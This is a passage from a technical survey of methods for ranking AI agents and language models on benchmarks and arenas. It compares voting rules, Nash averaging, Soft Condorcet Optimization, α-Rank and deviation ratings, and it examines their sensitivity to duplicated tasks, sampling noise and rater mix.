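A ballot does not record how far apart the agents finished. If X scores 51, 51 and 0 on three tasks and Y scores 50, 50 and 100, X wins by two tasks to one. This result is right if the scales are arbitrary, but bad if the scores are percentages of correct answers.

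Tiny differences in score also count as full victories. Lanctot and colleagues compared seven prompts that told a language model how to summarize descriptions of invented tourist destinations. Each of the five tasks had nine multiple-choice questions for a reader to answer from the summaries, with a small penalty for length. The prompt that asked for simple words was the Condorcet winner, while plurality and STV preferred one that asked for only the most important information. Nash averaging used two of the five tasks and put the Condorcet winner last. The scores were close and one question could decide a ballot, so neither ranking is good evidence about the prompts, although Lanctot and colleagues present the result as a failure of Nash averaging. An evaluator can reduce this problem by treating scores within the margin of error as ties.

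The other drawback, which Nash averaging largely avoids, is that copied tasks count more than once. Suppose the organizers of the pentathlon add a second version of the event in which A came first, B second and C third. A and C then beat each other in three events each. If the organizers add a third version, A beats C by four events to three and becomes the Condorcet winner.

Lanctot and colleagues accept this drawback because repeating a ballot also lets an evaluator give a task more weight. They demonstrate this on HELM, using one ballot for each of eight measures, including accuracy, bias and toxicity, to rank 37 models. With equal weights, text-davinci-002 came first under Borda and every Condorcet rule they ran. They then counted toxicity five times and bias and fairness three times each, as a cautious user might. There was no longer a Condorcet winner, and YaLM came first under seven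 of the nine rules.

Here the weights reflect a stated purpose, which they cannot do when an equilibrium sets them. But overlooking a duplicate task has the same effect as deliberately giving that task more weight, and a developer could choose weights that favour its own model. Evaluators therefore need to look for overlapping tasks before running the vote, and to publish the weights.

### Predicting Diplomacy games

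A ranking should also predict unseen results. Lanctot and colleagues tested this on their record of Diplomacy games. In each of 50 random splits, they built a ranking from 28,049 games and tested it on the other 3,000. The error for each test game was the Kendall tau distance between the ranking and the game's finishing order, which is the number of pairs of players that the two place in opposite orders. Each game has seven players, who form 21 pairs, so random guessing gets 10.5 wrong on average.

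In the 2023 results, Copeland had the lowest error. Approval voting also predicted better than Elo, plurality did about as well as Elo, and Borda did worse. Lanctot and colleagues could not test maximal lotteries, the rule they recommend, because the margin matrix for 52,958 players would have about 2.8 billion entries.

Copeland's advantage disappeared when Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, repeated the experiment with splits in which every player in a test game had also played in at least one training game. Copeland and Elo now had the same error, 8.34 pairs per game, and plurality was worse at 8.57. Whether voting rules predict Diplomacy better than Elo therefore seems to depend on details of the test. With about four games per player, no method can learn much about most players.

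### Soft Condorcet Optimization

The 2024 paper introduced Soft Condorcet Optimization, which did better, with errors of 8.05 and 8.10 in its two versions. It gives each agent a rating and looks for the ratings whose order contradicts the fewest pairwise results. Kemeny–Young has the same aim, but minimizing the number of contradictions directly would mean searching through all possible orders. Soft Condorcet Optimization replaces that number with a smooth function that a computer can minimize step by step.

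Each time a ballot ranks a above b, the method adds a penalty of

1 / (1 + e^((θ(a) − θ(b)) / τ)),

where θ(a) and θ(b) are the ratings and τ sets how sharply the penalty changes. The penalty is close to 0 if a's rating is well above b's, ½ if the two are equal, and close to 1 if b's is well above a's. The sum over all ballots therefore approximates the number of contradictions.

Bradley–Terry uses the same curve but takes the logarithm of the predicted probability, so its penalty has no upper limit. If b's rating is 5 units above a's and τ is 1, the penalty when a wins is 0.99 in Soft Condorcet Optimization and 5.01 in Bradley–Terry. Surprising results therefore change the ratings much more in Bradley–Terry.

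This difference can change the winner. Suppose two ballots rank three agents A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats both rivals by three to two. But A wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and C only 6, so Elo puts A first. Soft Condorcet Optimization puts C first, and Lanctot and colleagues prove that its best solution always gives a Condorcet winner the highest rating allowed. If N(c, b) ballots rank c above b and N(b, c) rank b above c, their joint penalty is

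N(b, c) + (N(c, b) − N(b, c)) / (1 + e^((θ(c) − θ(b)) / τ)).

When c wins the pairing, the bracket is positive and the penalty falls as c's rating rises. A Condorcet winner wins every pairing, so raising its rating always lowers the penalty.

The search may miss the best solution, because the total penalty can have several low points and the search may stop at the wrong one. Lanctot and colleagues tested the usual search on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public archive of preference data. When a Condorcet winner existed, the search ranked it first in 92% to 100% of cases for sets with up to 500 alternatives, but in only 56% for larger sets. In the 865 sets small enough to compute the Kemeny–Young ranking, the search's ranking differed from it on at most 4.3% of pairs on average, whatever the number of alternatives. A second version of the method has only one low point, so the search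 reliably finds it, but the resulting ranking does not always put the Condorcet winner first. In the five-ballot example it puts A first, as Elo does.

The method suits sparse data. In simulated tournaments of 20 agents, it came closest to the true ranking when 59% or more of the pairs had never played each other. Maximal lotteries were among the worst methods there, a serious drawback for leaderboards with many missing pairs. On Diplomacy the gain is modest, about a quarter of a pair per game. The method's error fell to 8.05 or 8.10 before rising again, so these figures are its lowest errors on the test games, which slightly favours the method.

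Soft Condorcet Optimization approximates Kemeny–Young, which is not clone consistent, so copies can affect its rankings, but it inherits a form of population consistency. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes Kemeny–Young as the only rule that combines consistency with the Condorcet criterion and equal treatment of the alternatives. This is compatible with the theorem that no deterministic rule has both population and Condorcet consistency, because that theorem concerns winners rather than whole rankings. If the same ranking contradicts the fewest results in each of two sets of ballots, it also contradicts the fewest when the sets are merged, but if the sets share only a winner, that alternative may not win after the merge.

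The same paper uses Soft Condorcet Optimization to combine rankings of game-playing algorithms, with 19 games as voters in one test and 360 in another. An exact search over rankings of 16 algorithms would have to cover about 21 trillion orders.

### A comparison with noisy scores

The tests on Atari and AgentBench start from a complete table of scores. In practice, evaluators pay for every run and want a reliable ranking early. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) compared methods as the scores came in, two agents on one task at a time. They measured average error over 10,000 rounds on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures below show the error in identifying and ranking the top three of eight agents.

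| Method | Simulated tasks | Simulated tasks with eight near-clones | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Maximal lotteries, repeated | 0.019 | 0.055 | 0.043 |
| Ranked pairs | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.028 |

The batch version of Nash averaging had errors of 0.124 and 0.178 on the two simulations, and an online version had 0.241 on Atari.

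Both kinds of data favour some methods over others. In these simulations, every task is a mildly distorted copy of one true ranking, and all scores lie on the same scale. These conditions are ideal for a plain average and bad for a method that looks for the most difficult tasks. Nobody knows the true ranking for Atari, so Lanctot and colleagues used the order with the fewest contradictions. Soft Condorcet Optimization aims to find this same order, so its first place on Atari is weak evidence that it is better than Elo.

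The near-clones raised the error of maximal lotteries and ranked pairs more than that of Elo, although those two rules are clone consistent and Elo is not. Clone consistency applies to a complete and accurate set of ballots. Here 16 agents shared the samples that eight had shared before, so each of the 120 pairs had far fewer comparisons, and noise often put other agents between a clone and its original. When each agent's scores were averaged on each task before being turned into ballots, the maximal lottery had an error of 0.016 with the clones present, about the same as Elo's.

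## Games with three or more players

Every vote on a chatbot leaderboard involves two models and a prompt, but the methods described so far pool the votes into a table comparing pairs of models. If one model is better at coding and another at translation, the pooled margin between them depends mostly on how many users asked about code. *Deviation Ratings* instead describes an arena as a game with three players, where two each choose a model and the third chooses a prompt. Anyone can submit many similar prompts to help a favoured model, so ratings for this game should not be affected by copies of prompts or models.

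The two model players have opposite interests, as before, but the prompt player also needs a payoff. One option is to reward it for separating the models by giving it a payoff equal to the gap between their two answers. It then earns the same as the winning model, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

### Why Nash equilibrium becomes inconvenient

Two-player zero-sum games have three convenient properties. A linear program finds an equilibrium quickly, any blend of two equilibria is another equilibrium, and a player can use a strategy from any equilibrium without knowing which one the opponent has chosen. All three can fail in other games. In an example from Liu and colleagues, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium and so is everyone driving on the right, but a driver who follows one among drivers who follow the other will crash.

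Another example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

| | Second swerves | Second goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First goes straight | 1, −1 | −12, −12 |

Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 11/12, and both choices have an expected payoff of −1/12. Blending the first two does not give another equilibrium. If each driver independently swerved half the time, going straight would have an expected payoff of −5.5 and swerving −0.5, so each would prefer to always swerve.

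Nash averaging selects the equilibrium with the highest entropy. In Chicken, this is the one where both drivers randomise, rather than either of the two where one swerves and the other goes straight. If each driver gets a second copy of "go straight", a driver who goes straight can choose between the copies with equal probability. This raises the drivers' combined entropy to 0.693 in each of the equilibria where only one swerves, compared with 0.689 in the equilibrium where both randomise, so Nash averaging now selects an equilibrium where only one swerves. For the driver who swerves, swerving is now rated −1 and going straight −12, although the two were rated equally before the copying.

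Nash equilibria are also harder to compute. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) note in *α-Rank* that finding one in a general game is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for PPAD-complete problems.

### α-Rank

Omidshafiei and colleagues replace the equilibrium with a model of evolution. Each player in the game has a population of m individuals, who all use the same strategy at first. Occasionally one individual switches to another strategy, chosen at random. Individuals tend to copy those who earn more, so the new strategy either spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next switch. The probability that it takes over is

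(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

where Δ is the new strategy's payoff minus the old one's, given what the other populations are doing. If the payoffs are equal, the probability is 1/m. The parameter α sets how strongly payoffs affect copying.

These takeovers form a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states. Each state assigns one strategy to each population. Over a long run, the chain spends a fixed share of its time in each state. These shares make up the stationary distribution, and α-Rank uses them as scores. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, the stationary distribution is unique for any finite α.

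The running example needs only one population, because both players choose from the same agents. When A meets B, A earns 0.2 and B loses 0.2, so Δ is 0.4. With α = 1 and m = 50, A takes over a population of B about 33% of the time, while B almost never takes over a population of A.

| | A | B | C | Copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.143 | – |
| α-Rank, α = 1 | 0.205 | 0.497 | 0.298 | – |
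| α-Rank, very large α | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | – |
| α-Rank, very large α, with a copy of C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At α = 1, B ranks first because the only agent that beats it does so narrowly, so a population of B lasts longest. A ranks last because C replaces it quickly. The maximal lottery also ranks B first, but it puts A second and C last because an agent's weight in the lottery depends on the margin between the other two.

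When α is very large, every better strategy that appears takes over and no worse one does, so the scores depend only on which strategy wins, not on the margin. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend large values because these tie the scores to Markov–Conley chains, which are groups of states that the process never leaves once only equal or better replies can take over. A game can have several such groups, and an infinite α would leave the process stuck in whichever it reached first. Evaluators therefore raise α step by step until the ranking stops changing. In the running example, this removes the differences caused by the margins at α = 1.

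The last row of the table shows that α-Rank is not clone invariant. New strategies appear at random from the list, so C now has two chances to displace A instead of one. A's share falls, and B takes the lead alone. A copy of C causes the same reversal with plain averages.

α-Rank is also limited by the size of the game, because its running time is polynomial in the number of combinations, and that number grows quickly. With 500 prompts and two model players choosing from 17 models each, there are 144,500 combinations, and a full table of transitions between them would have about 21 billion entries, though most are zero. *α^α-Rank* (2019) tries to ease this limit with stochastic optimisation. α-Rank remains in use for multi-agent learning. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games, includes it, and *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025)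 applies it to combinations of policies.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium and payoff ratings

Letting the players coordinate can also avoid the problems of Nash equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of choices from a distribution that everyone knows, and each player must decide whether to follow the mediator before learning which choice it has been assigned. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would do better by committing to one fixed choice while the others follow.

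In Chicken, the mediator can toss a coin to decide which driver swerves. Each driver then earns −1 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0. If one driver follows the mediator, the other would average −0.5 by always swerving and −5.5 by always going straight, so both prefer to follow the mediator.

The deviation gain of a choice is the change in a player's expected payoff if it commits to that choice. For player p and choice a′, it is

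the sum of σ(a) × [G(a′, others) − G(a)] over all combinations a,

where σ(a) is the probability of the combination, G is player p's payoff and "others" stands for what the other players do in a. In the coin-toss solution to Chicken, the deviation gains are −0.5 for swerving and −5.5 for going straight. A coarse correlated equilibrium is any distribution with no positive deviation gains. These conditions are linear in σ, so the equilibria form a convex set, and a computer can search it efficiently however many players there are.

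*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) uses this concept to extend payoff ratings beyond two players. A choice's rating is the player's average payoff when the mediator assigns it. A choice that the mediator never assigns would have no rating, so the paper recommends the highest-entropy distribution whose largest deviation gain is slightly above the minimum possible, which gives every combination some probability.

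Marris and colleagues rated English football clubs using a three-player game based on results from the 2018/2019 Premier League season. One player chooses the home club, another chooses the away club, and the third picks home or away and scores if that club wins. For the third player, home was rated above away, as expected. Among away clubs, Leicester and Crystal Palace had top ratings despite finishing in the middle of the table. In the two-player version, both belonged to a loose cycle with Manchester City, the only club that Liverpool did not beat.

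Payoff ratings lose clone invariance. Copying a choice adds combinations to the entropy calculation, which moves probability towards that choice and can change everyone's expected payoffs. Marris and colleagues claim consistent ratings for repeated strategies, but this probably means that a copy gets the same rating as its original, which does not guarantee that all other ratings stay the same.

### Deviation ratings

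*Deviation Ratings* solves this by using the deviation gains themselves as ratings, so it no longer matters which of several distributions produced them. The method solves a series of linear programs:

1. Find a distribution over combinations that makes the largest deviation gain of any player as small as possible.
2. Find the choices whose gain must equal this value in every such distribution. Make the value their final rating and freeze it.
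3. Minimise the largest gain among the remaining choices while keeping the frozen ones fixed, and repeat until every choice has a rating.

In step 2, the solver uses its dual variables to identify which choices to freeze. These variables measure how much the best value would change if a constraint were relaxed. Each round freezes at least one choice, so the number of rounds is at most the total number of choices across all players.

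In Chicken, the first program finds the coin toss between the two drivers. The largest gain from deviating is −0.5, for always swerving, and no distribution makes it smaller for both drivers. This fixes the distribution, so the second program rates going straight at −5.5. Deviation ratings are never above 0, and they measure how much a player would lose by committing to a choice instead of following the equilibrium. They can reverse the order of payoff ratings. Under the coin toss, going straight has a payoff rating of 1, because the other driver swerves whenever the mediator tells a driver to go straight. Its deviation rating is low because a driver who always went straight would crash half the time.

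Adding a second copy of going straight leaves every rating unchanged. The copy's deviation gain may not exceed the value being minimised, but this constraint is identical to the original's. The mediator can split the old probability of going straight between the two copies, but this does not change any player's payoff. The possible sets of deviation gains are therefore the same as before, and each program has the same solution. The argument works for any number of players and copies. It also covers an agent that only mixes the strategies of others, which receives the corresponding mixture of their ratings.

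In two-player zero-sum games, deviation ratings are Nash averages minus a constant, the value of the game, which is a player's expected payoff at equilibrium. This is because the deviation gain of a choice is its expected payoff against the opponent's equilibrium strategy minus that value. For A, B, C and D with log-odds as payoffs, the value is 0, so the deviation ratings equal the Nash averages given earlier, 0 for the three agents in the cycle and −0.93 for D.

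This equivalence can fail when there are several equilibria, and then deviation ratings are more stable than Nash averaging. In the earlier example where X and Y tie at the top, adding a copy of X reversed the order of W and Z under Nash averaging. Deviation ratings use the mixture of X and Y that minimizes the higher of W's and Z's scores, so W and Z both score −1.47, with or without the copy.

### A prompt player that looks for differences

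The theory leaves the payoffs open, and the choice of payoff for the prompt player matters most. Nash averaging rewards the task player for low scores. *Deviation Ratings* rewards it for differences instead. If T(i, t) is model i's score on task t, and the model players name i and j, the payoffs are

- first model player: T(i, t) − T(j, t)
- second model player: T(j, t) − T(i, t)
- task player: the absolute value of T(i, t) − T(j, t).

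Consider two models and two tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In the two-player game, the task player chooses Task 1 and both models score 0.1. In the three-player game, X gets a deviation rating of 0 and Y gets −0.5, which is the gap between them on Task 2. A task that every model fails no longer gets any weight, so a faulty answer key that gives every model 0 does not distort the ratings.

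But a faulty key that gives points at random could do more harm than before, because random points separate models. An inconsistent judge could do the same. Suppose a judge compares two equally good answers eight times and picks a winner at random each time, scoring it as 1 or −1. The mean of the eight scores will, on average, be about 0.27 away from zero, so the prompt player gets about 0.27 from noise alone. The prompt player also chooses the best of hundreds of prompts, which favours those where chance produced a large gap.

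*Deviation Ratings* applied the method to LiveBench, a benchmark that tests language models on 18 tasks, using data from August 2024. Plain averages and Elo gave almost identical ratings. Deviation ratings put four models in a tie for first place, and each had a task on which it was especially strong:

| Model | Strong task |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | code generation |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | summarising |
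| Llama 3.1 405B | a task labelled "other" |
| GPT-4o | "connections" |

*Deviation Ratings* argues that when each model fills a different niche, nobody can rank them without further assumptions. This is reasonable if the evaluator doesn't know what the models are for. But a company that wants a coding assistant does know, and a tie between the models hides the differences that matter to it. Breaking the ratings down by task helps, since it shows how much each task raises or lowers a model's rating. For LiveBench, four tasks account for the ratings, so the method still concentrates on a few tasks, as critics found with Nash averaging.

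The same paper compared the two kinds of task player on Atari, with 20 agents, including later programs such as Agent57 and MuZero. Four agents tied for first when the task player looked for hard games, and three tied when it looked for games that separate agents. Those three were a version of R2D2, which did well on Solaris; Agent57, which did well on Pitfall; and MuZero, which did well on Asteroids and Beam Rider. Human play ranked 18th by average score but 7th in the three-player game, because it did fairly well on games that were difficult for many programs.

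### King, rebel and prompt

Liu and colleagues also reward the prompt player for separating models, but they keep Nash equilibrium and look for a better way to choose among equilibria. In their game, a "king" and a "rebel" each name a model. The king's payoff ranges from −1, if the rebel's model gives a much better answer, to 1, if the king's model does. The rebel's payoff is the negative of the king's, except that it is always −1 if both name the same model. Without this rule, both could settle on one strong model, and the prompt player would get 0 whatever prompt it chose. Liu and colleagues use the king's ratings as the models' ratings.

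The method uses an equilibrium with noise, in which players choose better options more often but still make mistakes. It starts with noise so strong that players ignore payoffs and choose evenly among their options, then gradually reduces the noise and follows the equilibrium until the noise is almost gone. In nearly every game, this path leads to a single Nash equilibrium, called the limiting logit equilibrium.

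A copy changes where the path starts, because an even spread treats it as a separate choice. The path may then end at a different equilibrium from the one it would have reached without the copy. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the usual (Shannon) entropy with affinity entropy, which takes into account how similar choices are. They build a table K in which two choices with identical payoffs have similarity 1 and very different ones have a similarity near 0. Then they rescale each column so that its squares add up to 1, and call the result U. In the version they used, the affinity entropy of a mixture x is

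1 − the sum of the squares of the entries of Ux.

For two distinct choices, A and B, and a copy of B called B′, this equals 1 − x(A)² − (x(B) + x(B′))². It is highest when A has half the weight and B and B′ share the other half in any proportion. The path therefore starts from the same place as it would without the copy. The same starting distribution can also be used to select a coarse correlated equilibrium, by choosing the one closest to it.

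### Results on 17 language models

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts chosen to separate strong models, with answers from 17 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro made 544,000 judgments, comparing every pair of models on every prompt eight times, four times in each order to offset any bias towards the first answer.

The game has many equilibria, at least 80 of them pure, meaning that no player randomises. These 80 come from five prompts, each with a fixed king and any of the other 16 models as the rebel. A prompt produces such equilibria if the judge fully prefers one model's answer to all the others. The king and the prompt player then get their highest possible payoffs, and the rebel loses 1 whatever it does. The king is Gemini 1.5 Pro on two of these prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two and Gemini 1.5 Flash on one, so the choice of equilibrium can decide which model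 comes first.

Liu and colleagues also compared 128 mixed equilibria that give different ratings, including the one their method selects. They asked how well players would do if each independently chose one of the 128 to follow. The selected equilibrium was the least risky choice, which supports using it, although the game may have equilibria outside this sample.

The ranking from this equilibrium was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving by one or two places. The two rankings diverged when Liu and colleagues added repeated copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Gemini fell well down the Elo ranking with 250 such prompts, but stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even with 500. The rankings did change when the same methods used Shannon entropy, so the protection against repeated prompts comes from how the equilibrium is selected, not from equilibrium ratings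 in general.

Near-copies are a more realistic threat than exact ones. In another test, Liu and colleagues changed the payoffs of the added prompts by random amounts of up to 0.01. As they added up to 1,000 such prompts, the equilibrium rankings shifted gradually, while Elo became increasingly skewed. Under their strict similarity setting, the formula counts even prompts that differ this little as almost unrelated. A looser setting might protect better against near-copies, but it would also treat some distinct prompts as copies.

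The type of equilibrium also affected the ranking. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first alone with the Nash equilibrium but tied with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo with the coarse correlated equilibrium. All three gained most from comparisons with models of their own family. Liu and colleagues speculate that developers release models that compare well with their own earlier or smaller ones.

### Do these ratings lead to better models?

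Developers use leaderboards as targets, so a rating method can influence what they build. Liu and colleagues simulated this with models that have a level for each of several skills and prompts that test these skills in different proportions. A model's margin over another on a prompt is the difference in their skill levels, weighted by those proportions. Each round added a new model that took first place under the rating method in use. In one version, each round also added the best of 64 random prompts. With Elo, this was the prompt that separated models most on average, and with equilibrium ratings it was the prompt with the highest rating.

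Over 32 trials, maximising Elo made the models steadily more specialised, and adding prompts made this worse. Maximising equilibrium ratings kept skills diverse among both models and prompts. An Elo rating reflects performance on the average prompt. If half the average prompt tests one skill and a fifth tests another, a unit of improvement in the first skill raises the average margin by 0.5 and a unit in the second by only 0.2. Developers therefore keep improving the most common skill, and prompts that test it go on separating models. At an equilibrium, prompts gain weight if they separate the leading models, so other skills matter more once all the leaders are good at the common one.

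This mechanism is plausible, but the simulation assumes that developers care only about the leaderboard and treats diversity as the measure of success. If prompts are uneven because someone submitted many copies, a rating that ignores the excess gives developers a better target. But if half of all users really need the first skill, specialising in it serves them well.

*Deviation Ratings* reports a similar experiment with game-playing strategies. Each player started with eight random strategies, and in each round the simulation replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. In a three-player version of poker, both plain averages and deviation ratings moved the population closer to an equilibrium of the full game. In Sheriff, a negotiation game that is not zero-sum, only deviation ratings did. This test favours deviation ratings somewhat, because it measures distance from a coarse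 correlated equilibrium, the concept they are based on.

### One judge and chosen payoffs

The three-player game needs a result for every pair of models on every prompt. Arena's votes don't provide this because each user sees only two models' answers. *Deviation Ratings* used LiveBench for this reason, and Liu and colleagues used a language model as the judge.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, the judge in this evaluation, was also one of the 17 models rated, and it came first. Liu and colleagues warn that language models can rate their own answers too highly and that the ranking is not an objective assessment. The comparison between rating methods is less vulnerable to this bias, because Elo and the equilibrium ratings used the same judgments and only Elo changed when the copies were added. But clone invariance does not correct for a biased judge. The bias may matter more at an equilibrium than in an average,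 because equilibrium ratings depend heavily on a few prompts. If the judge overrates its own answers on those prompts, the others do little to correct the result. Repeating the evaluation with judges from other companies would show how much the ranking depends on Gemini, but each repeat would require another half a million judgments.

Designers also choose the payoffs, and no data can show that one set is correct. Rewarding the prompt player for difficulty tests models against the worst case, while rewarding it for separating models compares them where they differ. Neither payoff reflects how often people ask each kind of question. Averages do, but they also count every duplicate prompt. Designers could give the prompt player a bonus for common questions, but they would then have to decide which repeated prompts reflect real demand and which are just copies.

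## Checking whether the result survives a change in the data

The numbers in a results table come from samples, so another month of games or votes would give slightly different ones. An average changes by about as much as the data do, but equilibrium weights and ratings can change far more.

### How a small change can move the weight

In the running example, suppose A's win rate against B falls from 60% to 50.1% and then to 49.9%, while the other two win rates stay the same.

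| A's win rate against B | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Payoff rating of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 50.1% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 49.9% | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |

When A wins 50.1% of its games against B, there is still a cycle, so each agent's weight depends on the margin between the other two. At 49.9%, B beats both rivals and gets all the weight. The drop from 50.1% to 49.9% changes the result of one game in 500 between A and B, and none of C's results. But C falls from a tie for first place to a rating of −0.4, because A, the agent it beats, no longer has any weight.

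If A and B are exactly tied, every lottery that gives C zero probability and A a probability of at most one third is maximal. The jump is from one end of this range to the other.

Balduzzi and colleagues construct a similar jump by adding a ranking to a cycle. In the cycle, agent 1 beats agent 2, agent 2 beats agent 3, and agent 3 beats agent 1, each by log-odds of 1. In the ranking, agent 1 beats agent 2 and agent 2 beats agent 3, each by 1, and agent 1 beats agent 3 by 2. They multiply the ranking by ε and add it to the cycle, which reduces agent 3's lead over agent 1 to 1 − 2ε.

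| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, ε up to ½ | (1 + ε)/3 | (1 − 2ε)/3 | (1 + ε)/3 |
| Weight, ε above ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash average, ε up to ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash average, ε above ½ | 0 | −1 − ε | 1 − 2ε |

As ε passes ½, agent 1's weight jumps from ½ to 1, and agent 2's Nash average drops from 0 to −1.5.

This is consistent with their continuity theorem, which concerns only how well the old mixture performs in the new game. In the running example, the margin between A and B changes by 0.004 in the last step, so the old mixture can lose by at most 0.004 on average. It loses to B by about 0.0013, still winning 49.9% of games. A company that divides its traffic according to the old lottery therefore loses almost no performance. The theorem does not limit how much the weights or ratings published on a leaderboard can change.

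Four kinds of change can cause a jump, and each needs a different check.

| What changes | Check |
|---|---|
| The sample of games or votes | Resample the data and solve again |
| The agents in the pool | Leave out one agent at a time |
| The mix of tasks | Leave out or reweight tasks |
| The mix of raters | Solve for each group and for other group sizes |

### Sampling noise

After n games between two closely matched agents, the 95% margin of error on the win rate is about 1/√n. Telling 51% from 50% therefore takes about 10,000 games, and telling 50.1% from 50% takes about a million. The LMArena data that Khalaf and colleagues analysed contain 37,109 votes on 253 pairs of models, or about 147 per pair on average. With that many votes, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so in many of the closer pairs either model could be the one voters prefer.

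To see how much this matters, an evaluator can draw a same-sized sample with replacement from the recorded games, solve the game again, and repeat a few hundred times. Suppose each pair in the running example has played 20 games, with scores of 12–8, 14–6 and 18–2. About 72% of the resamples keep the cycle, 12% give B all the weight, and most of the rest contain a tie. With 100 games per pair and the same win rates, 97% keep the cycle.

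Reporting how often each agent receives weight is better than averaging the resampled lotteries. Near the jump in the example from Balduzzi and colleagues, about half the resamples would give weights of (½, 0, ½) and the other half (1, 0, 0). The average, (¾, 0, ¼), isn't close to either result. If some people cast many votes each, the evaluator should resample people instead of votes, because votes by the same person aren't independent.

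More data make the lottery harder to beat. Lanctot and colleagues note that the amount by which a maximal lottery computed from t samples can lose shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so four times the data halves it. It doesn't follow in general that the ratings in Nash averaging come within a similar error of their true values, though they also state this. For example, when A beats B 50.1% of the time, choosing B alone is within 0.002 of an equilibrium, but it gives C a rating of −0.4 instead of 0.

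### Leaving out an agent

In the running example, B is the sole winner if A is left out, C if B is left out, and A if C is left out.

For a maximal lottery, the evaluator only needs to test removing agents that have weight, because the lottery stays unbeaten when any other agent is removed. A Condorcet winner stays on top whichever rival is removed. But agents without weight can still affect the result when the evaluator rescales task scores, which is part of why adding two agents changed the task weights on Atari. They can also affect the order of agents lower in a ranking.

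No reasonable way of combining rankings passes this check on all possible data. One of Arrow's conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the order of two options to depend only on how the voters rank those two. Gordienko and colleagues treat instability to changes in the set of models as a violation of this condition, and a cycle as a violation of another condition, that the result must be a coherent ranking. To avoid both problems, they look for benchmarks where only certain patterns of rankings occur, such as single-peaked ones. Majority voting then gives a consistent order, and leaving out a model does not change the order of the others.

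Leaving agents out can't show how a future agent will affect the result. Evaluators can get some idea from past data by solving the game for the pool as it stood each month and counting how often a new agent changed the weights of the others.

### Changing the mix of tasks

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes cardinal benchmarks, which combine scores, from ordinal ones, which combine rankings. Nash averaging on task scores is cardinal in this sense, and voting-as-evaluation is ordinal.

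Zhang and Hardt measure two properties of a benchmark. Diversity is how much the ranking of the models differs from task to task, and sensitivity is how much irrelevant changes affect the overall result. Irrelevant changes include adding weak models and changing a metric in ways that shouldn't matter, according to *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), a software package for measuring both properties. Results on the BenchBench project page for seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks show that more diverse benchmarks are more sensitive. Zhang and Hardt also find that the overall rankings of existing benchmarks are highly unstable under irrelevant changes.

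Diversity makes a result fragile because disagreement between tasks brings margins closer to zero, and maximal lotteries can jump when a margin passes zero. If all ten tasks in a benchmark rank X above Y, five of them must change before the two models tie, but if the tasks are split six to four, a single change is enough. Diversity is still useful, because ten copies of one task would give a very stable ranking but measure only one thing.

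With Nash averaging, the first tasks to leave out are those with the most weight. On AgentBench, leaving out web shopping would break the tie between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo and put GPT-4 alone in first place.

Resampling tasks is a harsher test for Nash averaging than for a plain average. Drawing 50 tasks with replacement from a set of 50 repeats some and leaves out about 18. Nash averaging ignores copies, so the repeats don't change the leading agents' scores, and the resample affects those scores only by deleting more than a third of the tasks at random.

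### Changing the mix of raters

The raters can also change while each rater's opinion stays the same. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three models and two groups of users, one writing in English and the other in Spanish. Both groups prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3. English users prefer model 1 to model 3, but Spanish users prefer model 3 to model 1. Every margin is 0.6, or a win rate of 80%.

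Let α be the share of English users. In the pooled data, model 3 leads model 1 by 0.6 × (1 − 2α), so there is a cycle as long as α is below one half. The weights are then

(1, 1 − 2α, 1) / (3 − 2α).

Above one half, model 1 beats both others and gets all the weight.

| English share | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 25% | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 49% | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.495 |
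| 51% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the share of Spanish users falls from 51% to 49%, model 3 loses almost half of the total weight, although no user's preferences have changed. Only one model is then left in the lottery, and Spanish users prefer model 3 to it 80% of the time.

### Robust lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues respond by choosing a lottery for its worst case over a set of plausible margin tables. If 𝓜 is that set, the robust value of a lottery p is

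V(p) = the smallest value of pᵀMq over all tables M in 𝓜 and all lotteries q.

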